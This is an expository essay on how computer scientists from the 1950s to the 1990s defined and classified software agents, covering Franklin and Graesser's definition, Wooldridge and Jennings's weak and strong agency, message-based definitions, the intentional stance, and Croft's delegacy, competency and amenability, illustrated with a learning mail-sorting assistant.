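# Definitions and Typologies of Software Agents

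## What the word "agent" means and why programmers borrowed it

A software agent is a program that acts with some independence in a software environment (a mailbox, a file system, a network, a game world), usually on someone's behalf. Computer scientists have never agreed on a tighter definition. They disagree about how much independence a program needs, whether it must act for someone, and what other properties it must have. The debate intensified in the early 1990s, when agents became a popular research topic and, almost immediately, a popular commercial product. It produced many definitions, which state what counts as an agent, and fewer typologies, which sort agents into kinds. The debate has revived because developers now apply the word to systems in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools.

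### The doer and the representative

"Agent" is hard to define partly because it was an ordinary English word long before programmers used it. It can mean one who acts, or one who acts in place of another with permission. Franklin and Graesser (1996) drew this distinction in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* after collecting about ten definitions from colleagues and companies, and thought that all of them derived from one or both of these uses.

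An agent can be a doer, meaning anything that acts, or a representative, meaning someone who acts in another's place. A fox raiding a henhouse is a doer, while an estate agent is both, since representing someone involves acting. For this reason, Franklin and Graesser defined the doer and left further requirements for later.

Someone who thinks of an agent as a doer will ask how a program connects to its surroundings: what it senses, what it changes, and whether it keeps running without prompting. Someone who thinks of an agent as a representative will ask who the client is (the person or program the agent acts for), what the client has allowed, and whether the client got what he wanted. Courts ask much the same about human brokers. Two of the definitions that Franklin and Graesser collected illustrate the difference. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent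 anything that people can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. This definition doesn't require a client. IBM's does: a white paper from the company described agents as software that carries out operations on behalf of a user or another program, with some knowledge of that user's goals. Two people who fully understand how a program works can therefore still disagree about whether it is an agent. Most later disputes about what counts as an agent depend on which of the two senses the speaker means.

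### From soft robots to societies of experts

Both senses of "agent" appeared early in computing. Alan Kay, one of the designers of the modern graphical interface, gave the usual account of the term's origin in *Scientific American* in 1984. According to Kay, John McCarthy had the idea of an agent in the mid-1950s, and Oliver Selfridge coined the term a few years later, when both were at MIT. They envisioned a system that would take a goal from a person, carry out the necessary computer operations, and ask for advice when it got stuck. Kay called it a "soft robot" living inside the computer's world. Kay was writing some thirty years after the events, but an obituary in The Tech, *Oliver G. Selfridge ’45* (2008), also credits Selfridge with the term "intelligent agents". The obituary describes these as programs that observe changes in their environment and respond to them, a definition that,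 unlike Kay's, doesn't require a person to set the goal.

Proposals and publicity kept alive the idea of a machine that acts for its user. In 1968 J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, two of the people behind the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet), sketched a personal assistant and named it OLIVER after Oliver Selfridge. According to History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET*, the letters stood for On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder. "Vicarious" means acting in someone else's place, so the name described OLIVER as a representative. Apple's 1987 concept video *Knowledge Navigator* depicted a tablet computer with an agent called Phil, in a future where such agents would do research and manage calendars. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, came across the video during an argument about whether the term "agents"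 means anything useful.

Meanwhile, researchers were developing the sense of "agent" as a doer. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) described a computational object called an actor, "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages* (Hewitt, 1976), a memo that became a journal article in 1977, described actors in more detail. An actor has an action, which it performs when it receives a message, and a finite list of acquaintances, the other actors it has direct references to. Actors share no global state and interact only by sending messages. Hewitt wanted to supplement the usual picture of AI, one very intelligent person working on a problem, with a society of experts who give each other tasks and demand reasons.

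Actors are doers only in a very weak sense. Hewitt and his co-authors counted numbers and data structures as actors, and an actor needs no client. According to *Concurrent Object Oriented Programming*, Hewitt introduced the term for reasoning agents, and later work refined it into a model of concurrency, in which computations run at the same time.

Even so, Nwana's (1996) overview, *Software agents*, begins the history of software agents with Hewitt's actors and continues it through distributed AI, the study of how several problem solvers can share a task. That field held its first workshop in June 1980, with 22 people. Several of the contributions collected in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) already use "agent" for the individual problem solver. Kurt Konolige and Nils Nilsson wanted each agent to represent what the other agents believed and how they reasoned and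 planned.

Randall Davis and Reid Smith described the contract net, a scheme in which machines contract work out to each other. A machine with a task too big for it splits the task, keeps one piece, and announces the others. Idle machines assess how well the announced work suits them and may bid. The announcing machine, known as the manager, picks a bid and sends the winner an award message. The winner, now a contractor, can split its own piece and announce the parts in turn. This too is a kind of representation, with a program as the client. It is an easy kind because all the machines share a single overall task, so Davis could assume they would cooperate, whereas a person who hands work to somebody else's program can't assume that.

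Outside this small community, AI researchers paid little attention to whole agents before the 1980s. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, explain that researchers had studied abilities such as learning, reasoning and vision in isolation, expecting the parts to be easy to put together later.

From about 1990, researchers studied a wider range of agents. Nwana separates this work from the older strand, which had concentrated on agents with symbolic models of their world and how they coordinate. The newer agents included assistants that learn a user's habits and programs that travel between machines. Wooldridge and Jennings, in a 1995 survey, mention prototypes of information managers, which filter and fetch material for their users. A system at Carnegie Mellon University combined both strands. It arranged a visitor's day on campus by looking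 up the visitor's interests, choosing suitable faculty members, and sending messages to their calendar agents, or e-mails to those who had none. It then collated the answers and booked rooms, checking with a human organiser as it went. Each calendar agent was one of several problem solvers, as in distributed AI, and also represented a particular professor.

### Print monitors, fax redial and Foner's complaint

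By the mid-1990s Apple, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and many smaller firms had agent projects. Nwana cites a forecast by the market research company Ovum that sales of agent software in Europe and the United States would grow from $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion by 2000, but calls it perhaps overly optimistic. The prospect of such sales gave companies a reason to use the label generously. Nwana found one 1995 article that described search agents, report agents, packaging agents and help agents, and that counted print monitors (programs that look after a printer's queue) and fax redial (calling a busy number again) as simple agents, a standard that almost any program would meet.

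Foner (1993), in *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, had already objected to loose uses of the word. He was at the MIT Media Lab, where Pattie Maes's group was building assistants that learn from their users, so he had a stake in what "agent" meant. One of his examples was Magnet, which its makers advertised as the first intelligent agent for the Macintosh. It was essentially a file finder that could also perform an operation on the files it found. Another, At Your Service, gave the Macintosh a talking "Personal Assistant", again named Phil, which greeted the user at start-up, announced new mail and suggested breaks from typing. Foner thought it pretty trivial. At a 1992 symposium on agents, which drew at least a thousand people to MIT, a speaker from Lotus presented a spreadsheet for several users at once. Foner considered this respectable technology but could not see what made it an agent.

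Foner argued that vendors gave a program a human face and then concluded from the face that it must be an agent. He considered most of the products "barely autonomous, unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts". A batch job is work that a computer runs unattended at a set time. He also thought the products didn't inspire enough trust for anyone to give them more than a trivial task. He cited the journalist Steven Levy, who used Magnet to move some files and got the capitalization of the destination folder's name wrong. Magnet put everything it had found in the trash without telling him.

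Foner accepted Julia as an agent. Julia was a program that joined text-based multiplayer games as if it were another player. It mapped the game world on its own initiative, gave directions to anyone who asked, and carried messages between players who were not online together. Some players mistook it for a human for a while, but Foner did not call it an agent for that reason. ELIZA, the early conversation program, also imitates a human, but he would not call it an agent, partly because it has no autonomy.

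The complaint rested on a small sample, two Macintosh programs and a conference talk, but Nwana wrote three years later that it still applied. Nwana added that the arguments for calling most commercial products agents were circular, as were some in the research literature. By 1998, Jennings and colleagues were reporting fears that the hype would cause a backlash like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s.

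Researchers also had a plainer reason to want a definition, which was to explain how agents differ from other programs. Franklin and Graesser open their paper with a conversation they kept having, in which a friend hears about "autonomous agents" and objects that these sound just like computer programs. The objection is fair, but Nwana saw no chance of a consensus answer. Agent researchers don't have sole claim to their term the way fuzzy logicians do to "fuzzy logic", because travel agents and estate agents used it first, and even in software it covers very different kinds of work.

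### Definitions, clusters and typologies

A strict definition of "agent" gives conditions that are each necessary (nothing that lacks one is an agent) and together sufficient (anything that meets them all is an agent). "Whole number divisible by two" defines even numbers this way. Franklin and Graesser doubted that "agent" could be defined so precisely, since they thought only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. They proposed a strict definition anyway, knowing it would fail in borderline cases, because they hoped it would lead researchers to use their terms less ambiguously.

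Another option is a list of properties that agents often have, none of which is required. The maintainers of the software agents mailing list's question-and-answer page declined to give an authoritative definition and instead listed attributes, including autonomous, goal-oriented, collaborative, self-starting, adaptive and mobile. Such a list probably fits the way people use the word, but it does little to counter the makers of Magnet, who could always point to an item or two on it.

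A typology sorts things by their characteristics, such as whether an agent moves around a network or stays on one machine. People can share a typology even if they disagree about what counts as an agent. This appealed to Nwana, who would define an agent only when pressed, as something that acts for its user. He preferred to treat the word as an umbrella term and describe the types it covers, hoping to avoid "prolonged philosophical and sterile arguments".

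A typology still requires someone to decide what to classify. Nwana based part of his on three attributes, autonomy, learning and cooperation, and said that he was not claiming them as "a necessary or sufficient set". But he called something an agent only if it combined at least two of them, so he still used them to separate agents from other things. Definitions and typologies also fail in different ways. A counterexample can refute a definition, while a typology can tolerate many awkward cases and has a more serious problem if you can't infer anything else about a thing from its type.

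### Six test cases

Writers mostly use examples to argue about what counts as an agent, and some examples recur. Franklin and Graesser discuss the thermostat, the payroll program and the computer virus, Jennings and colleagues discuss the expert system, and Foner discusses the program that learns to sort mail. The coding agent is a recent addition to these examples.

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a chosen setting.
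- A payroll program calculates wages from employee records when someone runs it, delivers its output and stops.
- An expert system such as MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, takes facts from a user and returns advice.
- A mail-sorting assistant infers from its user's past filing where new messages belong, and files them there.
- A computer virus copies itself from one machine to another without the owners' permission.
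- A language-model coding agent takes a request from a programmer, then reads and edits files, runs tests and revises its changes in a loop until it reports that the work is finished or that it cannot go on.

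## Definitions that list the properties of an agent

Most definitions of "agent" from the 1990s are lists of properties. The best-known list has four items and comes from *Intelligent agents*, a survey by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995). Researchers in the field had not agreed on what "agent" meant. Carl Hewitt, the inventor of actors, had remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the disagreement mattered little while people were building useful things, but they worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term. They therefore distinguished a weak notion of agency, which they expected few people to dispute, from a strong notion that they expected to be more contentious.

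### The weak and strong notions of agency

Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually a program, with these properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other programs, and has some control over its actions and its internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
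- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

A year later, Jennings and Wooldridge's *Software Agents* (1996) illustrated all four properties with one imaginary program. A user asks it for cinema tickets on Saturday night and a table at a nearby restaurant. The program has information about the user's tastes, for instance that he is a vegetarian and prefers comedies to action films. It does the job on its own (autonomy) and negotiates with programs that represent the cinemas and restaurants (social ability). If the preferred restaurant is full, it tries another (reactivity). It might also look up the last train home from the station nearest the restaurant without being asked (pro-activeness).

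Reactivity and pro-activeness are easy to confuse, and the example helps show the difference. The program is reactive when it tries a second restaurant because the first one was full. It is pro-active when it checks the trains, because no event prompted it to do so and it had to work out that people who go out on a Saturday night will want to get home. A thermostat reacts, but it does nothing like checking the trains and has no other agents to talk to, so it seems to fail two of the four conditions.

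The payroll program isn't reactive, since it doesn't respond to its environment between runs. But Franklin and Graesser wondered how to classify one with a graphical interface and "a decidedly primitive communication language". If clicking on buttons counts as communication, almost any program with a window has social ability. The original list uses the phrase "some kind of" twice, once about control and once about language, and both times it makes the condition easy to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings don't seem to have wanted a strict definition. They suggested thinking of a weak agent as something like a Unix process, a running program with its own state. One of their examples is the softbot, or software robot, which acts by issuing commands, such as one to move a file, and senses its environment by issuing others, such as one to list a directory.

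The strong notion of an agent keeps the four properties and also requires that the builders conceptualise or implement the system using mental concepts normally applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers went further and worked on emotional agents or gave their agents animated faces.

The strong notion requires that a program be either conceptualised or implemented in mental terms. A program implemented in mental terms contains data structures for its beliefs and commitments, which anyone who reads the code can find. A program that people merely conceptualise in mental terms may have no such structures, but talking about it that way is enough to meet the requirement. So the strong notion already makes agency depend, in some cases, on how somebody looks at a program.

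Wooldridge and Jennings also list attributes that they left out of both the weak and strong notions. Mobility is the ability to move around a network. Veracity is the assumption that an agent won't knowingly pass on false information. Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask of it. Rationality is, crudely, the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs permit. The omission of benevolence matters most to anyone who thinks of an agent as a representative, because an agent under the weak notion may refuse a request, and none of the four properties that define that notion refers to a client.

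### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

To define an agent, Franklin and Graesser began with things they were sure were agents, including people, most animals, a mobile robot called Herbert and various programs, and looked for what these had in common. They put the answer into one sentence, in which each clause adds a requirement.

An agent must be situated in an environment and be part of it, so whether something is an agent depends on its environment. A robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in the dark, even though the robot itself is unchanged.

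An agent must sense its environment and act on it. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition requires little more than this. Franklin and Graesser noted that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program would be an agent. They wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, so they needed a stricter definition.

An agent must do these things over time. Once started, a software agent typically runs until it stops itself. Franklin and Graesser also applied this requirement to groups. Several scheduling programs, each of which may be an agent, may work together to arrange a meeting for their users. The group is not itself an agent, because it doesn't persist after finding a date.

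The agent must act in pursuit of its own agenda. That agenda can come from evolution or from the agent's designer, so a program whose every goal came from its programmer still qualifies. The clause does not require the agent to be independent of its client.

Lastly, the agent must act so as to affect what it senses in the future. Franklin and Graesser's explanation requires only that its present actions may change what it senses later. The agent doesn't have to intend this, although the words "so as to" suggest otherwise.

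A thermostat satisfies every clause of the definition. It runs for years, its agenda is the setting somebody chose, and the heat it turns on changes its next reading. Franklin and Graesser accepted that both thermostats and bacteria are agents. They put the thermostat at the low end of a scale, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure", and put humans at the high end. They mostly dismissed the objection, saying that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes and that anyone who proposes a definition takes that risk. Their better defence was that they were defining the broadest class of agents and expected other people to narrow it by adding properties such as learning or mobility. They conceded that the class was too large to be useful without such additions.

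In their view, the payroll program is not an agent, for two reasons. Its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and it does not act over time, because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. They thought most ordinary programs would fail one or both of these tests, however broadly one defined their environment.

That seems too confident. While discussing IBM's definition, Franklin and Graesser themselves raised the possibility of a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. Such a program would come closer to meeting the requirement that an agent act over time. Its output can also affect its later input, since real payroll programs keep running totals of pay and tax for the year, and each month's run reads the totals written by the last. One could object that the program is only reading its own records. But Franklin and Graesser treated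 files as the environment of their favourite software agent, Sumpy, which lives in a Unix file system and compresses and backs up files. Their definition doesn't settle whether the payroll program's records are part of its environment or part of the program, so somebody has to decide.

The spell checker is a more convincing example. An ordinary one runs when the user asks, marks the errors and stops, so it is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that corrected mistakes as the user typed "might well be" an agent. Both could use the same dictionary and rules. Franklin and Graesser concluded that a program's task doesn't settle whether it is an agent. That depends on how the program is connected to its surroundings while it works, which a programmer can often change without making the program more intelligent.

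### Agents as programs that exchange messages

Petrie (1996), in *Agent-based engineering, the Web, and intelligence*, praised Franklin and Graesser's survey but disputed their claim to have a formal definition. He wrote that no mathematician would recognise it as formal, because "senses in the future" is too open to interpretation. He had the same complaint about "autonomous" and "intelligent", which are subjective labels that people apply after dealing with a program and forming an opinion of it.

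Foner and Petrie knew the same facts about Julia, a game-playing program that Foner had accepted as an agent, but disagreed about whether they amounted to initiative. Julia mapped the game world unprompted. Petrie saw little initiative in this, arguing that the same could be said of almost any program that does background work while it answers queries. He also argued that Julia never interrupted anyone to volunteer information, except to deliver a message that a player had left.

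A definition by communication avoids this kind of dispute, because anyone can inspect the messages that programs send. In *Software Agents*, Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994) proposed one because programs written by different people, at different times and in different languages, can't work together. They suggested writing applications as agents, which are components that exchange messages with their peers in an expressive agent communication language. Objects in object-oriented programming also exchange messages, but a message can mean different things to different objects, while agents share a language in which its meaning is the same for every recipient.

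In *An Agent-Based Framework for Interoperability* (1997), Genesereth explained why the language has to be expressive. Suppose two circuit-board design programs need to share the positions of chips. One runs on a Macintosh and stores each position as a single number, the column times 65,536, plus the row. The other runs on a Unix workstation and stores the row and column separately. Ordinarily a programmer would write code to translate between the two formats. In Genesereth's scheme, the programs describe their notations in logical sentences, and a coordinating program called a facilitator works out the translation.

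The messages have two layers. An outer language, KQML, marks the type of message, such as a question, an assertion or a subscription, and an inner language carries the content. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, give the example of a program that requests the price of IBM shares. It sends a stock server an "ask-one" message with the question in the content field and a label for the reply. The server sends back a "tell" message with the same label and the price, 114. Software that cannot interpret content about shares can still recognise the message as a question and deliver the answer to the right place.

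Genesereth defined a software agent entirely by its behaviour: "A process is a software agent if and only if it acts like one." To act like one, a program must connect to a facilitator when it starts and describe what it can do. It then asks the facilitator for anything it can't do itself, and meets the facilitator's requests as well as it can. Labrou and Finin comment that Genesereth went as far as equating agency with the ability to exchange knowledge in an agent communication language.

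This criterion is easy to check, but it gives some odd results. Genesereth describes how to turn an old program into an agent without changing its code. A programmer writes a transducer, a second program that translates between the old program and the facilitator. The payroll program, which failed two of Franklin and Graesser's clauses, could become an agent in this way even if it went on calculating wages as before. The thermostat, which satisfied all of their clauses, is not an agent until someone connects it to a network and programs it to use the language. The two definitions therefore classify these examples in nearly opposite ways. They serve different purposes, since Genesereth wanted programs to cooperate and Franklin and Graesser wanted to know what foxes, robots and file-system programs have in common.

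The definitions also conflict on autonomy. In Genesereth and Ketchpel's scheme, a software agent "surrenders its autonomy" to the facilitator. Other agents may decline a request or negotiate for payment, but a software agent must comply whenever it can. Yet Wooldridge and Jennings cite this scheme's agents as an example of the weak notion, whose first listed property is autonomy. The two positions are compatible only if autonomy means working without direct intervention and doesn't include the right to refuse.

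Petrie agreed with defining agents by the messages they exchange, but thought this still included too many programs. He defined what he called typed-message agents as members of a community who must exchange messages to accomplish a task, using a shared protocol in which some message types have a meaning that doesn't depend on the application. He excluded any program that could communicate with the others using only a client/server protocol without making the group worse at its task. In a client/server protocol, one program sends a request and the other sends one reply, whereas in a peer-to-peer protocol either side can start an exchange.

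Petrie explained the test with a printer daemon, a background program that handles print requests. A user sends a file and gets back a message that it can't be printed. The message is unexpected and possibly helpful, as many people thought an agent's behavior should be, but Petrie found it hard to call the daemon an agent. He then imagined a daemon that also records that the request failed because a remote machine was down. When the machine comes back up the next day, the daemon sends a message asking whether the user still wants the file printed. This daemon begins to feel like an agent. An engineer can identify the difference, because the second daemon started an exchange, which a protocol with one reply per request would not have allowed.

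The same test excludes most of the commercial "search agents" of the time, such as BargainFinder. A user sends a query and gets back a response, and Petrie remarked that engineers already had a good word for such a program, "server". The test also mattered in practice because the web's protocol, HTTP, was built around request and reply, so an agent that tried to send several messages through an ordinary web program would lose some of them.

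Petrie acknowledged that his test would count some databases as agents if they used suitable message types, although most people consider databases too simple for that. These databases let a program subscribe to a topic and then send it news as it comes in. Petrie thought that real agents keep track of a shared task and reason about changes in it. Because this is difficult to demonstrate from outside, he used volunteered messages as an observable sign of it, but the subscription databases send such messages without doing any of the reasoning. He claimed only that the sign is necessary, and he considered a program more of an agent the more it collaborates through volunteered messages.

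Agent languages did not always make it easy for an agent to volunteer information. In Labrou and Finin's formal semantics for KQML, a program may send a "tell" message only if it believes the content and knows that the receiver wants to know about it. Strictly, then, an agent can't use "tell" to offer unsolicited information, which is what Petrie's better daemon seems to do. Labrou and Finin noted that a new message type with looser conditions would solve the problem.

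Huhns and Singh, in *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, kept the idea that agents belong in groups but dropped the requirement of a language. They proposed a test in which a system of supposed agents should change substantively when someone adds another one. Mail daemons and spreadsheets fail this test. It doesn't matter whether the agents communicate or how they work inside, as long as an observer can see the change. The result depends heavily on what counts as substantive, though. If someone adds a second thermostat with a different setting to a room, each thermostat will respond to temperatures that the other helped produce, which may count as a substantive change.

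### Agency as something an observer ascribes

Most of these definitions make agency depend on the program and its surroundings, and not on what anyone thinks of it. Jeffrey Bradshaw, who edited the 1997 collection in which Genesereth's chapter appeared, questioned this. He contrasted two approaches. A description lists the attributes that a program has, while an ascription is a judgement that some person makes about the program. Bradshaw suggested that agency is fundamentally an ascription, in which case no list of attributes will ever capture it. Put together with work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, the argument runs roughly as follows:

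1. The programs that people call agents have no architecture or implementation in common, so what unites them must lie in how people regard them.
2. To regard something as an agent is to explain its behaviour by beliefs, desires and choices.
3. People can explain the behaviour of anything at all in this way without contradicting themselves.
4. Therefore no list of properties separates agents from other things. What makes something an agent is that somebody has chosen to describe it in mental terms.

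Premise 1 is the weakest. Agents differ greatly in their internal design, but they can still have something in common. Franklin and Graesser's clauses concern how a system relates to its environment, not how it is built, so an animal and a program can both satisfy them.

Dennett's work supports premise 2. He distinguished three stances for predicting what something will do, using a chess-playing computer as an example. From the physical stance, one would predict its next move by tracing the electrical currents through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one ignores the circuits and assumes the program works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, one assumes the computer wants to win and knows the position on the board, and looks for the best move. Wooldridge and Jennings report that Dennett called anything whose behaviour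 people can predict from the intentional stance an intentional system.

*An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming* (Shoham, 1997) goes further than Dennett's account of prediction by defining an agent as an entity whose state someone views as consisting of mental components, such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. By this definition, agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". Someone who counts a bacterium as an agent because it senses and changes its surroundings will reject the definition, and Dennett's account does not require them to accept it.

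Premise 3 is much better supported. Shoham gave the example of a light switch, which one can treat as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will. It transmits current exactly when it believes that we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description is silly, but it is consistent and fits everything the switch does. Wooldridge and Jennings cite two formal studies, one by Nigel Seel and one by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, which found that even very simple machines can be consistently described this way.

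If premises 2 and 3 are both true, everything can be described in mental terms, so being describable that way can't distinguish agents from anything else. Only the choice to describe something that way could distinguish them, and that choice looks arbitrary. A salesman could make the light switch an agent just by describing it in mental terms, which is more or less what Foner had accused the vendors of doing. Michael Coen, who built a toolkit for software agents at MIT, complained in *Other Points of View* that the ascription view may be tenable as philosophy but that its benefit is unclear. He wanted a narrower term that could direct research. He had been surprised to see a classic expert system at a 1994 symposium on software agents.

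### Does the ascription have to earn its place?

The usual reply is that an ascription has to be useful as well as consistent. Shoham himself said that the story about the light switch "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to give a simpler description of what it does. He quoted John McCarthy, who had distinguished whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from whether it is useful. McCarthy thought such ascriptions are most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

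Wooldridge and Jennings defined an agent as a system "whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance". This excludes a light switch and probably a thermostat, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder" predicts nothing that "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" doesn't. A bacterium may be a better candidate, because "it is looking for sugar" predicts its movements reasonably well and few people could follow the chemistry. The definition improves on Franklin and Graesser's, which treats the thermostat and the bacterium alike.

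The standard is hard to apply because the result depends on which description one compares with the intentional one. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that even someone with a complete technical account of a computer would not use it to explain why a menu appears when a user clicks on an icon. They suggest that an intentional description might be more appropriate. Under Dennett's design stance, however, one can explain the menu without mentioning what the computer wants, by saying that the programmers made it appear when someone clicks there. If the intentional description only had to be better than a full mechanical account, every complicated program would count as an agent, including a large payroll system. It also has to be better than the best description of the program's design.

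Whether a program counts as an agent also depends on who is predicting its behavior. Wooldridge and Jennings write that the more people know about a system, the less they need to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. Taken literally, this means that a program could be an agent for its users but an ordinary program for its programmers, and that it could stop being an agent for the users once they learned how it works. One could avoid this by imagining an observer who knows everything about the program but has limited time to calculate. Such an observer might still predict the chess computer's move by looking for the best one. But the observer would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, because the intentional stance often gives a quick, rough prediction where the code would give a slow, exact one, and either could count as "better".

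Shoham's own programs are a special case. His language AGENT-0 gives each program beliefs and obligations, and treats a decision as an obligation to oneself. Shoham assumed that an agent commits itself only to what it believes it can do, and that it keeps a belief until it learns a contradictory fact. Mental terms predict the behavior of such a program well because the programmer built the program out of them. The programmer chose to call a certain data structure a belief, and Shoham admitted that his formal definitions fall far short of the full meaning of the everyday words. But whether the program contains that structure and follows those rules does not depend on how anyone chooses to look at it.

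Something similar is true of programs that nobody designed in mental terms. If ascribing goals is useful for one program and not for another, some difference between the programs must explain why. A person who knows only the goal of the cinema-and-restaurant program can predict that it will try another restaurant if the first is full. The prediction works because the program keeps track of what its user wants, has more than one way of getting it, and tries another when one fails. A definition could list these properties. The demand for usefulness therefore weakens the argument against lists, because it gives a reason for choosing some properties over others.

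A program can be easy to predict from its goal without acting for a client, so predictability gives no reason to list a client among the properties of an agent. For example, a computer virus that tries one weakness after another until it gets into a machine is easy to predict from its goal. Franklin and Graesser also count viruses as agents, although the machine's owner never asked the virus to do anything.

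## Delegacy, competency and amenability: Croft's definition

David Wallace Croft (1997), an engineer at the American non-profit research company Analytic Services (ANSER), defined an agent in *Intelligent Software Agents* as "one that is authorized to act for another" and wrote that agents have three characteristics: delegacy, competency and amenability. This was a short note that he posted on the web. It contains no experiments and hardly any argument, and it cites only three works, including Foner's complaint and Franklin and Graesser's paper. Franklin and Graesser had defined an agent as something that acts, whereas Croft defined it as something that acts for a client. His note is useful because it separates three things that a client might want to know about an agent.

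- Delegacy is "discretionary authority to autonomously act on behalf of the client". The actions include making decisions, committing resources and performing tasks.
- Competency is the capability to manipulate the problem environment well enough to accomplish the tasks. It includes skill in whatever specialised communication the work requires.
- Amenability is the ability to adapt behaviour so as to perform as well as possible, often in a changing environment, "in responsive pursuit of the goals of the client". Croft adds that it may be combined with accountability.

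Croft's examples of human agents are booking agents, sales agents and politicians, though he doesn't work through them. The booking agent fits the definition easily. A band's booking agent has delegacy if she can accept a club date without ringing the band first, competency if she knows the promoters and can read a contract, and amenability if she changes her approach when clubs close or the band decides it would rather play festivals. The politician fits less well. A legislator has plenty of discretion, but the client is an electorate whose members want incompatible things, so it is unclear whose goals the legislator should respond to.

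### From persistence to unreviewed rules

Croft then narrowed the definition twice, first to software agents, which are artificial agents that operate in a software environment, and then to intelligent software agents, which use AI to pursue their clients' goals. Delegacy, competency and amenability all change across these definitions.

Croft wrote that delegacy for a software agent centres on persistence. A user launches the program and forgets about it. The program keeps running in the background, acts by itself, and generally contacts the user only when it has results to deliver. Delegacy is "far more absolute" for an intelligent software agent, because the program can make up new rules for its own behaviour that no human may ever review. The client therefore has to trust it more, particularly if it spends the client's resources without explaining why, or sets off several complex operations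 before anyone can react.

The payroll program that starts itself once a month can stay in memory between runs, query the database, and offer settings and a monthly report. It then seems to fit everything Croft wrote about software agents in particular, but it still fails his general definition because it has no discretion over what to pay anyone.

A software agent's competency depends on the protocols of its environment, such as SQL for databases and HTTP for the web. Croft assumed that programmers would have to build these protocols in, which limits where the agent is useful. An intelligent software agent can also analyse the data it collects and find patterns that aren't obvious. It may communicate with people through ordinary text, speech and images.

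In a software agent without AI, amenability generally amounts to control options and status reports that a human has to read. Such agents are often brittle, and somebody has to modify the program to restore its performance when its environment changes. An intelligent software agent may instead monitor its own progress towards the client's goals and keep learning as it works. It may also infer what the client wants when the client doesn't know or can't say.

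### A mail-sorting assistant with and without learning

Researchers had already built mail-sorting assistants of both kinds. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) discusses an earlier system called Oval, in which a user writes rules that sort incoming messages into folders. The rules run without anyone invoking them, so the assistant has persistent delegacy. Its competency is its built-in ability to examine and move messages. Its amenability consists of the user's ability to edit the rules. If a mailing list changes its address, a rule that looks for the old address stops working until the user notices and edits it. Maes and Kozierok thought this approach required too much of users, who had to recognize when a rule would help, write it in an abstract language, and update it as their habits changed.

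Their own "mail clerk" learns from the user's actions. Each time the user deals with a message, the clerk stores a description of it (the sender, the recipients, keywords in the subject line, whether the user has replied) together with what the user did. For a new message, it finds the most similar stored cases, say five, giving more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well. Each case adds to the score of the action the user took in it, and closer cases add more. The clerk picks the action with the highest score and calculates a confidence level, which is high when the nearest cases are close and most of them have the same action.

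The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. If the clerk's confidence exceeds the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it performs the action without asking and records it for a report the user can request. In Croft's terms, the do-it threshold sets the clerk's delegacy. Maes and Kozierok suggested higher thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse, so a user could let the clerk file messages freely but almost never delete one.

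The clerk acquires part of its competency by learning patterns that nobody wrote down, for example that a user almost always saves messages from a certain mailing list in a certain folder. But Maes and Kozierok chose by hand which features of a message the clerk records. Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994), in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, used a fixed protocol to connect a similar agent to the commercial mail program Eudora. Croft's point about preprogrammed protocols therefore also applied to intelligent agents of the time.

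Croft's concern about rules that nobody reviews applies oddly to the clerk, which has no rules. It keeps individual cases and never generalises from them. A user can read what it did, and it can explain an action by pointing to similar messages, but it has no written policy for anyone to approve. As for amenability, the clerk follows changes in the user's habits by adding new cases and deleting the oldest when its memory is full. The user can also correct it by ignoring a suggestion or by marking an entry in the report as something not to do again.

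### Varying one characteristic at a time

Nothing in Croft's definitions makes one characteristic a consequence of another, and small changes to the mail clerk show that they can vary separately.

If a user sets the do-it threshold close to zero on the first morning, the agent has wide authority and hardly any skill. Lashkari and colleagues plotted how an untrained agent's confidence grew over about a hundred real messages to a graduate student. The agent made several mistakes very early, and with a do-it threshold near zero it would have carried out many of them. With the tell-me threshold at 0.1, it needed about 40 examples before it could consistently offer suggestions. That figure comes from one person's mail over three days and may not hold for other users, but any agent that learns only by watching its user has to start with no knowledge of what to do.

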